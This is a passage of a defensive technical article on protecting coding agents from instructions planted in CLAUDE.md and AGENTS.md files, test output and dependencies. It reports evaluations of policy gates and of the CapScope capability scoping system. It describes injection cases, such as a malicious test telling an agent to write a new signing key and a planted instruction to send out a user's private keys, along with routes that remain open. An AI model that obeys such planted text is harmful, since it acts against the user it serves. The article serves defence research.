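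A user can back up the instruction "do not run rails credentials" with a Claude Code permission rule that forbids that exact command. No permission rule can do the same for "Never commit secrets or tokens", because permission rules don't inspect what a commit contains. Many instructions depend on a condition, such as publishing a package only for a release. A permission rule can forbid the publish command or ask the user every time, but it can't recognise a release.

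The study measures whether a control exists, not whether attacks succeed, and a team may enforce a rule in some other way. Yan's method also found only about two thirds of the security rules in the files. Still, the result suggests how much protection depends on whether the model follows a team's rule or a planted one. Ana should turn the rules that do match into permission rules. If she replaces "never publish without asking me" with a permission rule that asks before `npm publish`, a planted sentence can't cancel it.

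#### Checking each action

A policy gate checks each tool request against fixed rules before the harness runs it. *LivePI* (2026) added one to the agent OpenClaw and reports that no attack in its tests succeeded. In 123 separate ordinary tasks, the gate sent eight tool calls for review and blocked 0.11% of calls. The researchers had written seven of the rules for the wallets, email accounts and other sensitive resources in their test environment, so the result shows how well a gate can work when the people writing its rules know what to protect.

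Hegelich and colleagues compared several kinds of gate on prepared attacks and 120 harmless programming actions:

| Gate | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known dangerous text patterns | 43.9% | 0% |
| Small language model as judge | 100% | 98.3% |
| The researchers' own fixed rules | 93.9% | 0% |

The judge, a small model called Qwen3 4B, stopped every attack by refusing almost everything. A larger model might do much better. The fixed rules did well on a test that their own designers had prepared. That test included only 120 harmless actions, so the true rate of false alarms could still be about 3%.

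Gates that check one action at a time can miss an attack spread over several. In 12 attacks of five steps each, even an ideal such policy missed four. Blocking sensitive actions once the agent has read untrusted text is a simple remedy, but it also stopped 10 of 12 legitimate tasks that began with an issue. Coding agents read untrusted text all the time, so the harness needs to track more precisely where each piece of data came from.

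#### Separate permissions for each agent

CapScope, the system described in *Authority Is Not a String*, gives each agent only the permissions that its part of the task needs. Before any agent reads the project's files, a separate model call uses only the user's request and the file names to predict which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. The harness checks this prediction, then uses it as a fixed upper limit on permissions for the whole task. When the main agent starts a subagent, it can pass on only permissions within that limit.

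Each permission is a capability with two parts, a kind of action and a condition on its target. The harness carries out a request only if the agent that made it holds a capability for that kind of action and the target meets the condition. Suppose an agent has to repair a failing login test:

```
whole task:    read project/**   write src/**   run pytest, mypy src/
test runner:   read tests/**                    run pytest
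patcher:       read project/**   write src/**
```

A malicious test prints a claim that the signing key has changed and an instruction for the agent to put a new one in `src/auth/keys.py`. The test runner may accept the claim, but it has no permission to write files. A single policy for the whole task would allow the change, because the repair requires writing to `src`.

The researchers tested this on five small Python repairs with the model qwen3.5-flash. They placed the same malicious request in a README, an AGENTS.md, a skill, a source comment or the output of a test, and ran each combination three times:

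| Permissions | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the attacks used ordinary actions such as changing a project file. With CapScope, the model still attempted the attack in 34 runs, but the harness nearly always blocked it. The model completed four fewer repairs than with no restrictions. In two of CapScope's seven failures, the prediction had left out a permission that the repair needed. The model often repeated a request after a refusal, which accounts for some of the extra time.

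Three of the 15 attacks in AGENTS.md succeeded, and none of the 60 elsewhere did. Text that reaches the main agent can influence which permissions it requests for a subagent, within the limit for the task. But the main agent also read the README and the skill, so the automatic loading of AGENTS.md may explain the difference. With so few attacks, it could also be chance.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) points out that the test was narrow, covering only one harness and five Python repairs. Larger tasks are harder to predict and would probably need more exceptions. File names are another weakness, because the first model call reads them and an attacker who supplies a dependency can put an instruction in one. The researchers did not test this.

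CapScope also doesn't control what an allowed command does. If an agent may run `pytest`, the project's own code runs too, and a sandbox has to limit that code. Under NVIDIA's guidance, the sandbox should block network connections except to approved addresses, keep files outside the project out of reach, and provide only the passwords the current task needs. A planted instruction to send out Ana's private keys then fails, however the file arrived. An instruction to approve a bad pull request or import the wrong package may still succeed, because approving pull requests and importing packages are part of the agent's job.

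### The example tree with defences in place

Suppose Ana starts Claude Code in `/work/shop/api`, and all three kinds of planted file are present:

```
/work/
├── CLAUDE.md                     written by another user of the server
└── shop/                         contains .git
    ├── CLAUDE.md                 the team's file, plus a line from a less privileged agent
    └── api/
        └── vendor/
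            └── lib/
                └── CLAUDE.md     written by the library's author
```

The table adds one defence at a time and shows which planted text can still reach her agent.

| Defences in place | `/work/CLAUDE.md` | Planted line in `shop/CLAUDE.md` | `lib/CLAUDE.md` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loads at launch | Loads at launch | Loads when the agent opens a file in `lib` |
| Search ends at `shop` | Does not load | Loads at launch | Loads when the agent opens a file in `lib` |
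| `vendor` excluded as well | Does not load | Loads at launch | Does not load |
| Instruction files also read-only to agents from the start | Does not load | Never gets into the file | Does not load |

Claude Code has no documented setting that ends the search at `shop`, but Ana gets the same result here by excluding the files in `/work`. With Codex, she would need only the last defence.

Three defences are enough for this tree, but a small change can defeat them. The library's text loads if the team moves `lib` to a directory that isn't on her list, or if the team's own CLAUDE.md imports a file that the library's author can edit. A colleague can also merge a harmful line into `shop/CLAUDE.md` without noticing. Limits on what the agent can do still apply in all these cases.

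The last table lists the drawbacks of each defence and the planting cases that the defence does not stop. "Parent" means a shared parent directory, "dependency" includes pull requests, and "weaker agent" means an agent with fewer permissions.

| Step | Defence | Where it exists | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Stop at the project root | Codex, Claw Code; Hermes Agent at launch | Useful parent files no longer load | Dependency and weaker agent; parent if the attacker can plant a `.git` |
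| Search | Skip files with another owner | Search functions in Crush | May reject colleagues' files | Dependency; weaker agent under the same account |
| Search | Exclude paths | Claude Code | Someone must keep the list current | Any path not on the list |
| Writing | Make files read-only to agents and builds | Recommended by NVIDIA; few harnesses come close | People must make every change by hand | Parent; dependency files that a person downloads |
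| Writing | Require review | GitHub, through CODEOWNERS | Maintainers' time | Parent; installed packages; uncommitted files |
| Writing | Load from the main branch during review | Workflows that a team sets up itself | New instructions have no effect until merged | Parent; text already merged |
| Loading | Show each file's path | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Claw Code | Very little | All three, unless someone acts on the list |
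| Loading | Lower the role of nested files | Gemini CLI, for files loaded on demand | Teams' own nested rules carry less weight | Parent and top-level files; text that a subagent receives as a task |
| Loading | Scan for injections | Hermes Agent | False alarms | All three, when the wording looks ordinary |
| Acting | Enforce permissions outside the model | Permission rules and sandboxes; CapScope as a prototype | Slower work and some failed tasks | All three, for harm within the agent's permissions |
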